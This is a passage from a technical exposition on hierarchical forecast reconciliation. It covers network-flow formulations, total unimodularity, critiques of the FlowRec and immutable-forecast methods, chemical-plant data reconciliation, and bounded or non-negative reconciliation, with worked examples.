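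The constraint matrix $C = [\,I\;\;-A\,]$ often doesn't have this form. In Di Fonzo and Girolimetto's hierarchy of five bottom-level series and three aggregates, each bottom-level series appears with the same sign in the total's row and in its own parent's row. Subtracting the two parents' rows from the total's row leaves the total minus its two children, which puts the matrix in the required form. The resulting network has four nodes and eight arcs.

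Step 4 requires a separable loss, which a diagonal weight matrix provides by giving each arc its own cost. MinT with correlated errors has the same network constraints, but the cost of adjusting one forecast depends on the adjustments to the others, so it is not an ordinary minimum-cost flow problem.

### Two crossed groupings

Suppose both stores sell tea and coffee, and the company forecasts total sales, sales by store, sales by product, and sales of each product in each store. These nine series don't form a tree, because tea sold in store A is part of both the store's total and the tea total.

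They do form a network. The total splits into the two stores, and each store splits into tea and coffee. The four store-product flows then merge by product, and the two product flows merge back into the total. The network has six nodes and nine arcs, one arc per series. The middle part is the classic transportation problem, in which several origins ship goods to several destinations at least cost. Here the stores are the origins and the products the destinations.

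The idea extends to a network with a tree on each side. A family of sets is laminar if any two of its sets are disjoint or nested, so the groups in a tree form a laminar family. *Online Appendices for Designing Random Allocation Mechanisms* (Budish, Che and colleagues, 2012) calls constraints that split into two such families a "bihierarchy". The flow splits as it moves down one family's tree, then merges as it moves up the other's.

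Network flows can represent some fairly complicated data, such as the 555 Australian tourism series that Sharma and colleagues use as one of their benchmarks. The series divide visitors by state, zone and region, and divide the visitors to each place by four purposes of travel. The flow can run from the national total through states and zones to regions, split by purpose, and then merge back through zones and states to a national total for each purpose. The network has 252 nodes, one of them redundant, which matches the 251 aggregates in the data.

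### Why networks give whole numbers

A company can't send out a third of a lorry, so it matters whether a whole-number answer exists. The relevant property is total unimodularity, which a matrix has if every square submatrix, formed by picking equal numbers of rows and columns, has determinant 0, 1 or −1.

In *Discrete Optimization*, Uetz gives the theorem that the node-arc incidence matrix of any directed graph is totally unimodular. The proof is by induction on the size of a square submatrix. If some column is all zeros, the determinant is zero. If some column has a single nonzero entry, expanding along that column gives plus or minus the determinant of a smaller submatrix. Otherwise every column has both its +1 and its −1, so the rows sum to zero and the determinant is zero.

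Hoffman and Kruskal showed in 1956 that if the constraint matrix is totally unimodular and the right-hand sides and bounds are whole numbers, every corner of the feasible set has whole-number coordinates. A corner is the unique solution of a square system of constraints that hold with equality. By Cramer's rule, each coordinate is a whole number divided by the determinant of that system, which is 1 or −1.

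Under absolute error, if the base forecasts and bounds are whole numbers and the feasible set isn't empty, at least one optimal reconciled forecast consists of whole numbers. We can write $\tilde y = \hat y + p - q$, where $p$ and $q$ are the nonnegative upward and downward adjustments. The loss is then $\sum_i w_i(p_i + q_i)$, which is linear, and the constraint becomes $Cp - Cq = -C\hat y$. The enlarged matrix is still totally unimodular, so every corner of the feasible set has whole-number coordinates, and the linear loss attains its minimum at a corner.

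Other optimal forecasts may have fractions. With equal weights, $(110.5, 64.5, 46)$ and $(100, 60, 40)$ both change the two-store forecast by a total of 20 units, the smallest change possible for a coherent forecast. Minimising squared error does not guarantee a whole-number solution, because the minimum need not be at a corner. It gave $(106.67, 63.33, 43.33)$ from whole-number forecasts.

The same theorem helps with rounding, whichever loss is used. Rounding each entry of that answer to the nearest whole number gives $(107, 63, 43)$, which no longer adds up. A forecaster can instead bound each series by the whole numbers on either side of its value. The fractional forecast satisfies these bounds, so the feasible set isn't empty, and each of its corners is a coherent whole-number forecast, such as $(107, 64, 43)$. On a network, a forecaster can therefore always round a coherent forecast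 so that it still adds up and no series moves by a full unit. For a table with row and column totals, operations researchers call this matrix rounding.

For trees, the matrix $A$ that computes the aggregates is totally unimodular. Rothvoss (2023) sets the proof as an exercise in *Problem Set 5*, for any 0–1 matrix whose rows describe a laminar family. Budish and colleagues prove the corresponding result for bihierarchies. *Total Dual Integrality from Directed Graphs, Crossing Families, and Sub- and Supermodular* derives whole-number optima from laminar constraints in the same way, for a wider class of problems that includes those covered by the max-flow min-cut theorem.

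### Where networks stop

The theorem also gives a test, because series cannot all be flows on the arcs of a network if whole-number bounds on them force a fractional value.

Let the company distinguish sales in person from sales by delivery, and forecast a total for each store, each product and each channel. Suppose it offers only three of the eight combinations:

- $x$, tea sold in person in store A;
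- $y$, coffee delivered from store A;
- $z$, tea delivered from store B.

The other five have an upper bound of zero. Now require sales of exactly 1 unit for store A, 1 for tea and 1 for delivery. Then

$$x + y = 1, \qquad x + z = 1, \qquad y + z = 1,$$

and the only solution is $x = y = z = \tfrac12$. Three crossed groupings are therefore not a network in general. Adding more series, such as tea sold in store A through either channel, doesn't help, because the same bounds still force the same halves. The rounding guarantee fails too, since every coherent whole-number alternative changes some series by at least a full unit.

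Two groupings can also fail if both have a middle level. Suppose stores A and B are in the north and store C is in the south, while green and black tea belong to the category tea and espresso belongs to coffee. The company also forecasts crossed subtotals such as tea in the north. It sells green tea and espresso in A, black tea in B, and espresso and black tea in C, and nothing else. Five totals must each equal 1:

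| Total that must equal 1 | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Store A | Green tea in A, espresso in A |
| Espresso | Espresso in A, espresso in C |
| Store C | Espresso in C, black tea in C |
| Black tea | Black tea in C, black tea in B |
| Tea in the north | Black tea in B, green tea in A |

The totals link the five sales figures in a ring, and each pair of neighbours must sum to 1. The values therefore alternate between some number and 1 minus that number, and because five is odd, they must all be ½. Retailers commonly have both a location tree and a product tree, so they should check which subtotals they forecast before assuming that a network exists. Without the crossed subtotals, the two trees form a bihierarchy and the network exists.

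Reconciliation remains a convex problem when the adding-up constraints cannot be written as a network flow. General solvers for linear or quadratic programmes still apply, but the special network algorithms and the guarantee of whole-number solutions do not.

### Forecasting paths through a network

Sharma and colleagues' framework, FlowRec, starts from an actual network, such as one that moves goods from suppliers to stores, whereas the network so far has been a way of drawing sums. They forecast the flow through each node, along each arc (which they call an edge), and along each path from an origin to a destination. The path flows are the bottom-level series.

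For example, suppliers 1 and 2 send goods to one depot, which serves stores A and B. Each store has two suppliers, so there are four paths: 1 to A, 1 to B, 2 to A and 2 to B. With five nodes and four arcs, that makes 13 series. The summing matrix stacks a node-path matrix $V$, an arc-path matrix $E$ and an identity matrix:

$$S = \begin{bmatrix} V \\ E \\ I \end{bmatrix}, \qquad
V = \begin{bmatrix} 1&1&0&0\\ 0&0&1&1\\ 1&1&1&1\\ 1&0&1&0\\ 0&1&0&1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad
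E = \begin{bmatrix} 1&1&0&0\\ 0&0&1&1\\ 1&0&1&0\\ 0&1&0&1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The columns of $V$ and $E$ are the four paths in the order above. The rows of $V$ are supplier 1, supplier 2, the depot, store A and store B. The rows of $E$ are the two arcs into the depot and the two arcs out of it. An entry is 1 if the path in that column uses the node or arc in that row.

Under their conservation theorem, the arc flows produced by $S$ obey flow conservation, where the supply at a node is the flow on paths that start there minus the flow on paths that end there. This holds because a path passing through a node uses one arc into it and one arc out of it, so its contributions cancel, leaving only the paths that start or end at the node. For instance, with path flows of 6, 4, 3 and 7, each supplier sends 10, the depot receives and sends 20, store A gets 9 and store B gets 11.

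The printed theorem needs two corrections. It multiplies $S$ by the full base forecast, which is impossible here because $S$ has 4 columns and the forecast has 13 entries. The proof uses only the path forecasts, which amounts to bottom-up forecasting, but the cancellation works for any path values, so every coherent forecast conserves flow, whichever loss produced it. The proof also has a sign error because it sets supply equal to inflow minus outflow. For supplier 1, that difference is −10, but the supply is 10.

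### MinT does not need a tree

MinT already works on general networks, although Sharma and colleagues present FlowRec as extending it to them from trees. They write, mistakenly, that MinT cannot handle stores with several suppliers because its covariance estimation assumes that each node has exactly one parent. The sample covariance comes from past forecast errors and doesn't involve parents, and the derivation of the MinT formula uses only the fact that $Cy = 0$. Di Fonzo and Girolimetto state the formula for any set of linearly independent constraints and apply it to 95 Australian GDP series that combine an income side with an expenditure side.

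The same formula reconciles the depot network. Suppose the base forecast is 5 for each path, 10 for each arc, each supplier and store B, 23 for store A, and 20 for the depot. With equal weights, $\tilde y = S(S'S)^{-1}S'\hat y$ gives 6.8 for each path to store A and 4.2 for each path to store B. Store A then receives 13.6, store B receives 8.4, and the depot handles 22. This is MinT with an identity covariance matrix, and also FlowRec with squared loss and no bounds.

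The theorem that relates the two methods has a slip that hides this. It requires $S\tilde y$ to equal a given vector and then inverts $SS'$, but for the depot network $SS'$ is a $13 \times 13$ matrix of rank 4, so it has no inverse. The formula is correct with $C$ in place of $S$ and zero on the right-hand side, and FlowRec is the special case of MinT with equal weights.

Any reconciliation method will fail with the wrong constraints. MinT, for example, will produce wrong answers if an analyst gives it the summing matrix of a tree when the stores have several suppliers, as in the illustration that opens Sharma and colleagues' paper. But they also note that $S$ can encode any network structure, and MinT can use that $S$ too. The network formulation's contribution is a separate set of algorithms for separable losses and bounds.

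### When path forecasts break the reduction

To use those algorithms, Sharma and colleagues rewrite the problem as a minimum-cost flow, and their running-time results for sparse networks depend on this step. The step has a gap because their loss has a term for each path as well as terms for the arcs. Costs in an ordinary minimum-cost flow depend only on arc flows, which don't determine path flows.

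Suppose every arc in the depot network carries 10 units. The path flows could be $(10, 0, 0, 10)$, $(5, 5, 5, 5)$ or $(0, 10, 10, 0)$. If the base forecasts for the paths are $(10, 0, 0, 10)$, the total absolute error on the paths is 0, 20 or 40 respectively. An algorithm that uses only arc flows cannot distinguish these solutions, because their arc flows are identical.

One remedy is to drop the path terms, but this works only if the list of paths is complete. The node terms can stay, because splitting each node into an entrance and an exit, joined by a new arc, turns the flow through the node into an arc flow. In a network without cycles, any non-negative flow that obeys conservation breaks down into flows along paths from origins to destinations. But the paper's algorithm includes only paths with observations, so some may be missing. Suppose supplier 1 delivers only to store A and supplier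 2 only to store B. Sending 10 units from supplier 1 to the depot and 10 from the depot to store B conserves flow, but no combination of the permitted paths produces this flow.

The alternative is to give each path its own arc. In the depot example, this means drawing direct arcs from each supplier to each store, which gives the same network as for stores and products. This works because a supplier and a store together identify a path. With two suppliers, two depots and two stores, all connected, identifying a path also requires the depot, and the node totals are the totals of a three-way table. The example with tea, coffee and delivery then applies unchanged, so no network can represent all the series.

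Listing the paths can also take a lot of computation. A network with twenty layers of two nodes, where every node is linked to both nodes in the next layer, has 76 arcs but more than a million paths. Sharma and colleagues say that FlowRec doesn't require explicit path enumeration. That can hold for the version without path terms, but computing a loss with a separate forecast for every path requires listing them.

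### Measured flows in chemical plants

Chemical engineers use the same mathematics to balance measured flows. Pipe meters are imprecise, so their readings violate the rule that mass in equals mass out. Data reconciliation replaces the readings with the closest set that satisfies the balances. Greg Stanley and Associates' *A Guide to Data Reconciliation* dates the field to a 1961 paper by Kuehn and Davidson, who solved the case of linear constraints analytically. Narasimhan and Bhatt's *Deconstructing Principal Component Analysis Using a Data Reconciliation Perspective* (2015) dates the technique to the early 1950s. Both dates fall after Stone's work on national accounts and well before MinT.

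The formula that Narasimhan and Bhatt give is exactly MinT's, with the balances as $C$ and the covariance of the meter errors as $\Sigma$. Their example has six streams and four balances:

$$F_1 + F_2 = F_3, \qquad F_3 = F_4, \qquad F_4 = F_5 + F_6, \qquad F_6 = F_2.$$

Fresh material $F_1$ joins recycled material $F_2$, the mixture passes through a unit, and the output splits into a product $F_5$ and a stream $F_6$ that is recycled. The balances imply that $F_5 = F_1$ and $F_6 = F_2$, so despite the loop, this is the two-store sales problem with two measurements of the total and of each part.

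In 1,000 simulated samples, reconciliation reduced the error of every stream, from 28% for $F_1$ to 61% for $F_4$, which had the noisiest meter. These are gains under ideal conditions, because the simulation used zero-mean errors with known variances. The published root mean square errors are about 32 times too large for the stated meter noise, apparently because the sum of squares was not divided by 1,000, but this doesn't affect the percentages.

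Engineers also had to deal with pipes that have no meter, which correspond to series that nobody forecasts. When Narasimhan and Bhatt kept only the meters on $F_1$, $F_2$ and $F_5$, the error of $F_1$ fell by just 13% and that of $F_2$ didn't fall at all. In the graph, merging the nodes at the two ends of each unmetered stream leaves a single node, with $F_1$ flowing in and $F_5$ flowing out. Stream $F_2$ becomes a loop from that node to itself and drops out of the balance, so there is nothing to check its reading against. *Reconciliation of process flow rates by matrix projection. Part I* (1983) does the same with algebra, using a projection matrix to remove the balances that involve unmeasured flows.

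Mah, Stanley and Downing brought graph theory into the field in 1976. They introduced an "environment node", the outside node in the construction above, and treated a change in a tank's contents as another flow. On a problem with 32 nodes and 61 streams, reconciliation reduced the total absolute error by 42% to 60%, depending on how many streams had meters. A forecaster could treat stock the same way as tanks when deliveries and sales differ by the change in stock.

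The method is still in use. *Flow Fusion, Exploiting Measurement Redundancy for Smarter Allocation* (2024) applies it to petroleum production, where a typical constraint is that one flow equals the sum of all the others. The method assumes that meters have no systematic errors, which the paper warns is often false even after calibration. Forecasts have the same problem when they are persistently too optimistic.

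Stanley (1982) explains in *Online Data Reconciliation for Process Control* that reconciliation spreads a gross error from one bad meter over all the estimates, so the sizes of the adjustments don't reveal which meter failed. In the two-store example with equal weights, each of the three forecasts moves by 6.67 units, whichever one was wrong.

Stanley's plant also had two parallel towers, and when one was shut down, its flow meters often didn't read zero. He set both the reading and its variance to zero so that reconciliation couldn't change the reading. In the network, this amounts to giving an arc lower and upper bounds of zero.

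## Bounds: capacities, non-negativity and forecasts that must not change

Reconciliation without bounds always has a solution, because forecasting zero sales for every series is coherent. Adding bounds can leave no solution, so a forecaster should check that one exists before choosing weights.

### Can the bounds be met?

In a tree, one pass from the bottom level to the top is enough to check whether the bounds conflict. A parent can take any value from the sum of its children's lower limits to the sum of their upper limits. If the parent has bounds of its own, its range is the overlap between those bounds and the range from its children, and the limits of this overlap enter the sums one level up. The bounds conflict exactly when some overlap is empty.

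Suppose stores A and B make up the north and store C is the only other store. A must sell 50 to 60 units, B 30 to 40, and C at most 50. Then the north can sell 80 to 100 and the company 80 to 150. If the company's warehouse can handle 90 units, the range for the total shrinks to 80 to 90 and the problem has a solution. If the warehouse can handle only 75, there is no solution, because the north must sell at least 80.

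The check is exact because any value in a parent's range can be split into values within its children's ranges. We can therefore start from any value left in the top series' range and work down to build a coherent forecast. The pass visits each series once, and an empty overlap shows where the bounds conflict.

Crossed groupings need a stronger test than checking each tree separately. In the company whose two stores both sell tea and coffee, suppose store A has a contract to sell at least 60 units and can sell at most 20 units of coffee, and the company has only 30 units of tea. These bounds pass the check in the tree of stores and in the tree of products. But together they limit store A to 50 units, so it can't meet its contract.

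Hoffman's circulation theorem (1960) gives the exact condition for a network. For every set $X$ of nodes, the flow that must enter the set cannot exceed the flow that can leave it:

$$\sum_{a \text{ into } X} \ell_a \;\le\; \sum_{a \text{ out of } X} u_a .$$

Any feasible flow must satisfy this condition, and Hoffman proved that the condition is also sufficient. In the example, let $X$ contain the nodes for store A and for tea. At least 60 units must enter $X$ through store A's total, but at most 50 can leave, 20 as coffee from store A and 30 as the tea total. A network with 252 nodes, like the one for Australian tourism, has $2^{252}$ such sets, but a maximum-flow algorithm can find one that violates the condition without listing them all. For series that don't form a network, a linear programme can check feasibility.

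### The price of a capacity

If the feasible set isn't empty, the squared loss has exactly one minimum on it. The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions identify this minimum. They extend the earlier Lagrange conditions with one multiplier for each upper bound, $\mu^+_i$, and one for each lower bound, $\mu^-_i$:

$$W(\tilde y - \hat y) + C'\lambda + \mu^+ - \mu^- = 0, \qquad \mu^+ \ge 0,\quad \mu^- \ge 0.$$

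A multiplier can be positive only if its bound is binding, so $\mu^+_i(\tilde y_i - u_i) = 0$ and $\mu^-_i(\ell_i - \tilde y_i) = 0$. Because the problem is convex and its constraints are linear, a feasible vector is optimal if and only if such multipliers exist.

Suppose store A can sell at most 60 units. With equal weights, the unbounded answer was $(106.67, 63.33, 43.33)$, which exceeds the limit. Setting store A to 60 leaves one free number, store B's sales, and minimising over it gives

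$$\tilde y = (105,\ 60,\ 45).$$

The adjustments are $5$, $-10$ and $-5$. The condition for the total gives $\lambda = -5$, which also satisfies the condition for store B, and the condition for store A then gives $\mu^+_A = 5$. All the signs are right, so this is the optimum.

The obvious shortcut is to take the unbounded answer, cut store A down to 60 and add up again, which gives $(103.33, 60, 43.33)$. It is coherent and within the bounds, but its squared distance from the base forecast is 155.6, compared with 150 for the optimum. The KKT conditions show what the shortcut misses. If $W$ is diagonal, they reduce to

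$$\tilde y_i = \min\bigl\{u_i,\ \max\{\ell_i,\ \hat y_i - (C'\lambda)_i / w_i\}\bigr\}.$$

So clipping is correct for each series, but only with the right $\lambda$. The unbounded answer has $\lambda = -6.67$, and once store A hits its limit, that value makes the other two forecasts move too far. With $\lambda = -5$, the formula gives 105 for the total, 65 for store A, clipped to 60, and 45 for store B. With a single constraint, finding $\lambda$ is a search over one number, because the total minus the parts can only fall or stay level as $\lambda$ rises. (When $W$ has off-diagonal entries, the series no longer separate and this formula fails.)

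The multiplier $\mu^+_A = 5$ is the rate at which the adjustment loss, half the squared distance, falls as the capacity limit rises from 60. Raising the limit to 61 reduces the loss from 75 to 70.75. This reduction of 4.25 is a little less than 5 because the multiplier falls as the limit rises. The multiplier is 3.5 at a limit of 61 and zero from 63.33 upwards, where the limit stops binding.

The shadow price of a capacity limit is measured in units of the adjustment loss, not money. A shadow price of 5 means that a small increase in the limit would reduce the loss by about 5 per unit of added capacity. To estimate the profit from a larger store, a planner also needs margins and costs, which don't appear in the problem.

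### Demand and shipments

Whether $(105, 60, 45)$ is a sensible forecast depends on what the base forecasts predict, because a capacity limits what a store can ship or sell but not what customers want.

If all three base forecasts are for sales, the bounded answer makes sense. We know that store A's forecast of 70 is at least 10 units too high before we compare it with head office's forecast. Correcting that error leaves a smaller gap to split between store B's forecast and head office's, so B's forecast rises from 43.33 to 45.

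If the forecasts are for demand, the limit shouldn't enter the reconciliation, because store A running out of stock at 60 is no evidence about how many people want to shop at store B. The reconciled demand stays at $(106.67, 63.33, 43.33)$, and a separate calculation turns it into shipments. If customers who find store A out of stock go home, A ships 60, B ships 43.33 and the company ships 103.33. This is the earlier clip-and-add answer, which didn't solve the optimisation problem but is the correct way to calculate shipments here.

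It still does not account for uncertainty. Suppose demand at store A will be either 53.33 or 73.33, with equal probability, so that it averages 63.33. With a capacity of 60, the store ships either 53.33 or 60, an average of 56.67. In general, the expected value of a capped quantity is below the cap unless the quantity is certain to reach it. A reconciled forecast exactly at a capacity is therefore a little too high if we read it as an expected value.

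Demand and shipments can appear in one hierarchy if unmet demand gets its own series, with demand equal to shipments plus unmet demand. The capacity then bounds only the shipments. These constraints do not enforce the rule that demand goes unmet only when shipments have reached capacity. The pairs of shipments and unmet demand that satisfy this rule do not form a convex set, so it is simpler to reconcile demand first and compute shipments afterwards.

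(Past sales have the same problem. A store that often sells out has sales records that understate demand, and a model fitted to them produces a sales forecast, whatever its label.)

### Positive forecasts can become negative

The most common bound is a minimum of zero. Reconciliation can violate it even if every base forecast is positive, as with the earlier store forecasts of 117 and 3. In a smaller example, head office forecasts 10, store A forecasts 15 and store B forecasts 1. The store forecasts add up to 6 more than the head office forecast, so with equal weights each forecast moves by 2 and the result is $(12, 13, -1)$.

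| Method | Total | Store A | Store B | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bounds | 12 | 13 | −1 | 12 |
| Exact optimum with a bound at zero | 12.5 | 12.5 | 0 | 13.5 |
| Set to zero, add up again | 13 | 13 | 0 | 14 |
| Set to zero, keep the total | 12 | 12 | 0 | 14 |

The exact optimum lies halfway between the two shortcuts. The Lagrange multiplier on store B's bound is 1.5. With weights of $1/\hat y_i$, Wang and colleagues' theorem covers this two-level hierarchy, and the reconciled forecasts are $(12.31, 11.54, 0.77)$.

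In an ordinary hierarchy, only the bottom-level series need a non-negativity constraint, because sums of non-negative numbers are non-negative. Substituting $\tilde y = Sb$ leaves a non-negative least squares problem. Wickramasuriya, Turlach and Hyndman (2020) were the first to study this problem for forecasts, in *Optimal non-negative forecast reconciliation*. They compared three algorithms in simulations with growing numbers of series. Block principal pivoting was clearly the fastest, followed by projected conjugate gradients.

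Block principal pivoting starts with a guess of which series are zero at the optimum. It fixes those at zero, solves the ordinary least squares problem for the others, and checks the KKT conditions. If they fail, it fixes every free series that has a negative value, frees every fixed series that has a negative Lagrange multiplier, and solves again. Switching many series at once can make the algorithm cycle, so a backup rule takes over when needed and guarantees that it finishes. In the small example, both stores start free and the least squares solution puts store B at −1. The algorithm then fixes store B at zero, gets $(12.5, 12.5, 0)$ and stops.

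Girolimetto tested this algorithm against several alternatives:

- **Operator splitting** solves a general quadratic programme by alternating between a linear system and a step that moves values back inside their limits. The matrix of the linear system hardly changes between rounds, which saves work. The method handles any bounds, not just zero.
- **Negative correction**, from Kourentzes and Athanasopoulos, collects the negative values with their signs reversed, makes this correction coherent and adds it to the forecast. For $(12, 13, -1)$ the correction is $(0.33, -0.33, 0.67)$, which leaves store B at −0.33. Each further round removes two thirds of what remains. Here the forecasts approach the exact optimum, but in general neither that nor convergence is certain.
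- **Iterative fixing** sets the negative forecasts to zero, treats them as unchangeable and reconciles the rest, repeating until nothing is negative.
- **Set-to-zero** replaces negative bottom-level values with zero. One version then adds up again. The others keep the top total and take the excess from the positive series, in proportion to their values, to the squares of their values or to their error variances.

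Girolimetto's example of a total of 40 with parts 35, −5 and 10 shows how the versions of set-to-zero differ. Setting −5 to zero and adding up again gives a total of 45. To keep the total at 40, the other versions take 5 units from the two positive parts, leaving 31.11 and 8.89 under the proportional rule and 30.38 and 9.62 under the squared rule. The squared rule protects small series by taking most of the cut from the largest one. Girolimetto describes these versions as leaving the upper levels unchanged, but the formula preserves only the top total. If the negative value is in one region and the cut falls partly on another, both regional totals change.

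### Where iterative fixing goes wrong

Iterative fixing looks like block principal pivoting, except that it never releases a series it has fixed. Girolimetto gives an example in which this matters. It has two overlapping aggregates, $a_1 = b_1 + b_2$ and $a_2 = b_2 + b_3$, and the outer parts, $b_1$ and $b_3$, have twice the weight of the other series. The numbers are as follows.

| | $a_1$ | $a_2$ | $b_1$ | $b_2$ | $b_3$ |
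|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base forecast | −1.533 | 0.741 | −0.877 | 1.560 | −0.122 |
| No bounds | −0.611 | 0.651 | −1.339 | 0.728 | −0.077 |
| Exact optimum | 0.226 | 0.316 | 0 | 0.226 | 0.090 |
| Iterative fixing | 0.256 | 0.256 | 0 | 0.256 | 0 |

Without bounds, $b_1$ and $b_3$ are both negative, so iterative fixing sets both to zero. But raising $b_1$ to zero pushes $a_1$ up, and $b_2$ has to fall a long way to compensate. That leaves $a_2$ too low, so $b_3$ should now be positive, and the exact algorithms release it from its bound.

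The weighted squared distance is 6.707 instead of 6.685, only about 0.3% more, and it took three negative base forecasts to produce that difference. The method's definition is also flawed as printed, because it fixes every negative entry at zero. That would include the aggregate $a_1$, which would force $b_2$ and everything else to zero. The figures in the table come from fixing only the bottom-level series, which is what an implementation should do.

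### Accuracy and time on tourism data

Girolimetto's main experiment used monthly visitor nights in Australia from 1998 to 2016. Removing duplicates, such as zones that contain a single region, reduced the 555 series to 525. The forecasts also had to add up over time, from months to years, so each year has 28 values per series and 14,700 in total. Of the 525 monthly series, 239 contain at least one zero. Girolimetto made base forecasts from 85 starting points, using exponential smoothing on logarithms, so none could be negative. All seven reconciliation methods still produced negative values.

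Each non-negative method had a lower average error than the base forecasts. The improvement over unbounded reconciliation was smaller and not always statistically significant, and it was clearest for the monthly bottom-level series. For the aggregates, unbounded reconciliation often did about as well. Wickramasuriya, Turlach and Hyndman had found a similar pattern, with negligible gains at the most detailed level and negligible losses for the aggregates.

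This pattern is expected from the arithmetic. If the outcome cannot be negative, zero is always closer to it than a negative forecast is, so setting negative bottom-level forecasts to zero cannot make any of them less accurate. But when the forecasts are added up again, every total that includes a changed series rises, and a total that was about right becomes too high.

Block principal pivoting and operator splitting gave the same forecasts, as two exact methods should, and on these data iterative fixing agreed with them. Set-to-zero was about as accurate and sometimes better, in particular when adding up again or using the squared rule. There is nothing contradictory about a shortcut beating the exact optimum, since the optimum minimises the adjustment and not the forecast error. (When a guarantee about the error does exist is a matter for the section on accuracy.)

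The methods differed much more in computing time:

| Method | Time in Girolimetto's experiment |
|---|---|
| Set-to-zero | About the same as reconciliation without bounds |
| Block principal pivoting | Slower, but a good compromise among the exact methods |
| Iterative fixing | Fine with diagonal weights, slow when each reconciliation is slow |
| Operator splitting | Fast for small problems, slow for series and time together |
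| Negative correction | Slowest, even with a tolerance of $10^{-3}$ where the exact methods reached $10^{-6}$ |

If forecasts only need to be non-negative, set-to-zero seems hard to beat on this evidence, though the evidence comes from one data set. The case for an exact method is stronger when there are other bounds. Suppose the total in the small example cannot exceed 12.5. Setting store B to zero and adding up again gives a total of 13, which breaks the limit, while the exact optimum $(12.5, 12.5, 0)$ satisfies it.

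Set-to-zero was first used on solar power, by Di Fonzo and Girolimetto (2022) in *Enhancements in cross-temporal forecast reconciliation, with an application to solar irradiance forecasts*. Their data are simulated output in California, with 318 bottom-level series and 6 aggregates, at intervals from an hour to a day. An exact method has to keep 7,632 hourly values non-negative for each day. They were replicating an earlier study that reconciled across places and over time in two separate steps, and found that that study's final forecasts had problems with both non-negativity and coherence. According to the manual for their software, the two-step heuristics can impose non-negativity only in the first step, so the second step can push values below zero again.

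### The bias that a bound introduces

A non-negative quantity can have an unbiased estimator. The average of past counts, for example, is never negative and is an unbiased estimate of the expected count. *Coherent Hierarchical Forecasting for Proportion and Discrete Time Series* (2026) therefore goes too far in describing it as well known that no such estimator exists. Bias arises when an unbiased forecast would sometimes be negative and a bound removes only the negative values.

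Suppose a county has exactly 100 inhabitants, 99 in a town and 1 in a hamlet. The county figure is fixed. The estimate for the town is 99, and the estimate for the hamlet is either −2 or 4 with equal probability, so it is right on average. With equal weights, reconciliation gives the following results:

| Estimate for hamlet | Town, no bound | Hamlet, no bound | Town, bounded | Hamlet, bounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
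| −2 | 100.5 | −0.5 | 100 | 0 |
| 4 | 97.5 | 2.5 | 97.5 | 2.5 |
| Average | 99 | 1 | 98.75 | 1.25 |

The bound makes the hamlet's forecast too high on average, and because the county's figure is fixed, the town's forecast must be too low by the same amount.

This happened in the 2020 US census. To protect privacy, the Census Bureau added random noise to its counts. The noise averaged zero, but it made the tables inconsistent and some small counts negative. The bureau then adjusted the noisy counts by constrained least squares and rounding, so that they were non-negative whole numbers that added up to the exact population of each state. When it evaluated the method, it found that small counts tended to come out too high and large ones too low, as in the county above.

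A bound can bias a forecast and still make it more accurate. In the example, the hamlet's mean squared error falls from 2.25 to 1.625 and the town's falls by the same amount, so anyone interested in only one of these places is better off with the bound. The bias becomes a problem when someone adds up many small places. An error of a quarter of a person in each of 1,000 hamlets adds up to 250 people, because the errors have the same sign and don't cancel. A retailer with thousands of slow-selling products has the same problem if it sets negative forecasts to zero and sums the results. If the total has a good forecast of its own, this is a reason to prefer a version of set-to-zero that preserves it.

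### Forecasts that must not change

Sometimes a forecast must stay fixed. An expert may have adjusted the figure for the whole company or for an important product, and other departments may already be using it. In the general problem, we fix a forecast by setting its lower and upper bounds equal to the base forecast. For example, fixing head office's forecast gives $(100, 60, 40)$, which the reconciled forecasts approached earlier as the weight on the total increased.

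Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal reconciliation with immutable forecasts*, work out which forecasts can be fixed together. Earlier methods could fix only forecasts on one level. Theirs can fix forecasts on different levels, such as the top total and a few individual products, and also works for crossed groupings. In one application, an online supermarket in China, they chose which series to fix by how much training data each had.

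The rule comes from linear algebra. With $n_b$ bottom-level series, any $n_b$ series can serve as a basis for the hierarchy if their rows in $S$ form an invertible matrix. All other series then follow from the basis, and the forecaster may fix any part of it. In the two-store example, the total and store A form a basis, because

$$\begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

is invertible. Fixing them at 100 and 70 determines store B, at 30. Fixing all three is impossible unless the forecasts already add up, and so is fixing a region together with all of its stores.

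Zhang and colleagues prove that if the base forecasts are unbiased, the reconciled ones are too. They also combine fixed forecasts with non-negativity, but this no longer preserves unbiasedness. The method as printed does not guarantee that all the adjustable forecasts are non-negative, although they say it does, because it bounds the adjustable series in the basis but not the series calculated from them. Suppose the base forecasts for the total, store A and store B are $(10, 15, 1)$, the total is fixed at 10, and the basis is the total and store A. The method sets store A to 12, which satisfies its bound, but store B then becomes −2. Bounding store B too gives the correct answer, $(10, 10, 0)$. Zhang and colleagues warn that a negative fixed forecast can make other series negative, and they advise making sure that the base forecasts are not negative, but this does not prevent the problem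 here because all three base forecasts are already positive.

Their derivation also contains another error: it starts from the loss with the full inverse covariance matrix, then replaces that matrix with the inverse covariance of the adjustable series alone. The two are different unless the errors of the fixed series are uncorrelated with the rest. With the earlier error variances of 50, 100 and 50, a covariance of 60 between the total and store A, and the total fixed at 100, the problem they state has the solution $(100, 62.82, 37.18)$, but their formula gives $(100, 56.67, 43.33)$. The first solution treats the fixed total as correct, in which case store A's error variance is only 28 and its forecast deserves more trust. The formula ignores the correlation between the total's error and store A's. One can argue for either, but a user should know which one the software computes.

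The main reconciliation function in *FoReco*, an R package (Girolimetto and Di Fonzo, 2026), has options for fixing forecasts and setting bounds. Bounds can apply to any series, including aggregates, and to particular months or quarters. The user can choose between operator splitting, which finds the exact optimum, and a quick heuristic that moves the reconciled forecasts to their limits without further optimisation.

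### Limits from parts that nobody forecasts

Bounds can also restrict totals indirectly. Suppose a shop forecasts its sales of gifts, its sales of kitchenware and its sales overall. Some items are only gifts, some are only kitchenware, and some are both. Call their sales $x_1$, $x_3$ and $x_2$. Then

$$\text{gifts} = x_1 + x_2, \qquad \text{kitchenware} = x_2 + x_3, \qquad \text{all} = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 .$$

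No equation links the three totals, because any three numbers correspond to some values of the parts. But the parts cannot be negative, so neither category can exceed overall sales, and overall sales cannot exceed the two categories together. If the forecasts are 30 for gifts, 40 for kitchenware and 80 overall, $x_2$ would have to be −10. The closest forecast with no negative parts is $(33.33, 43.33, 76.67)$.

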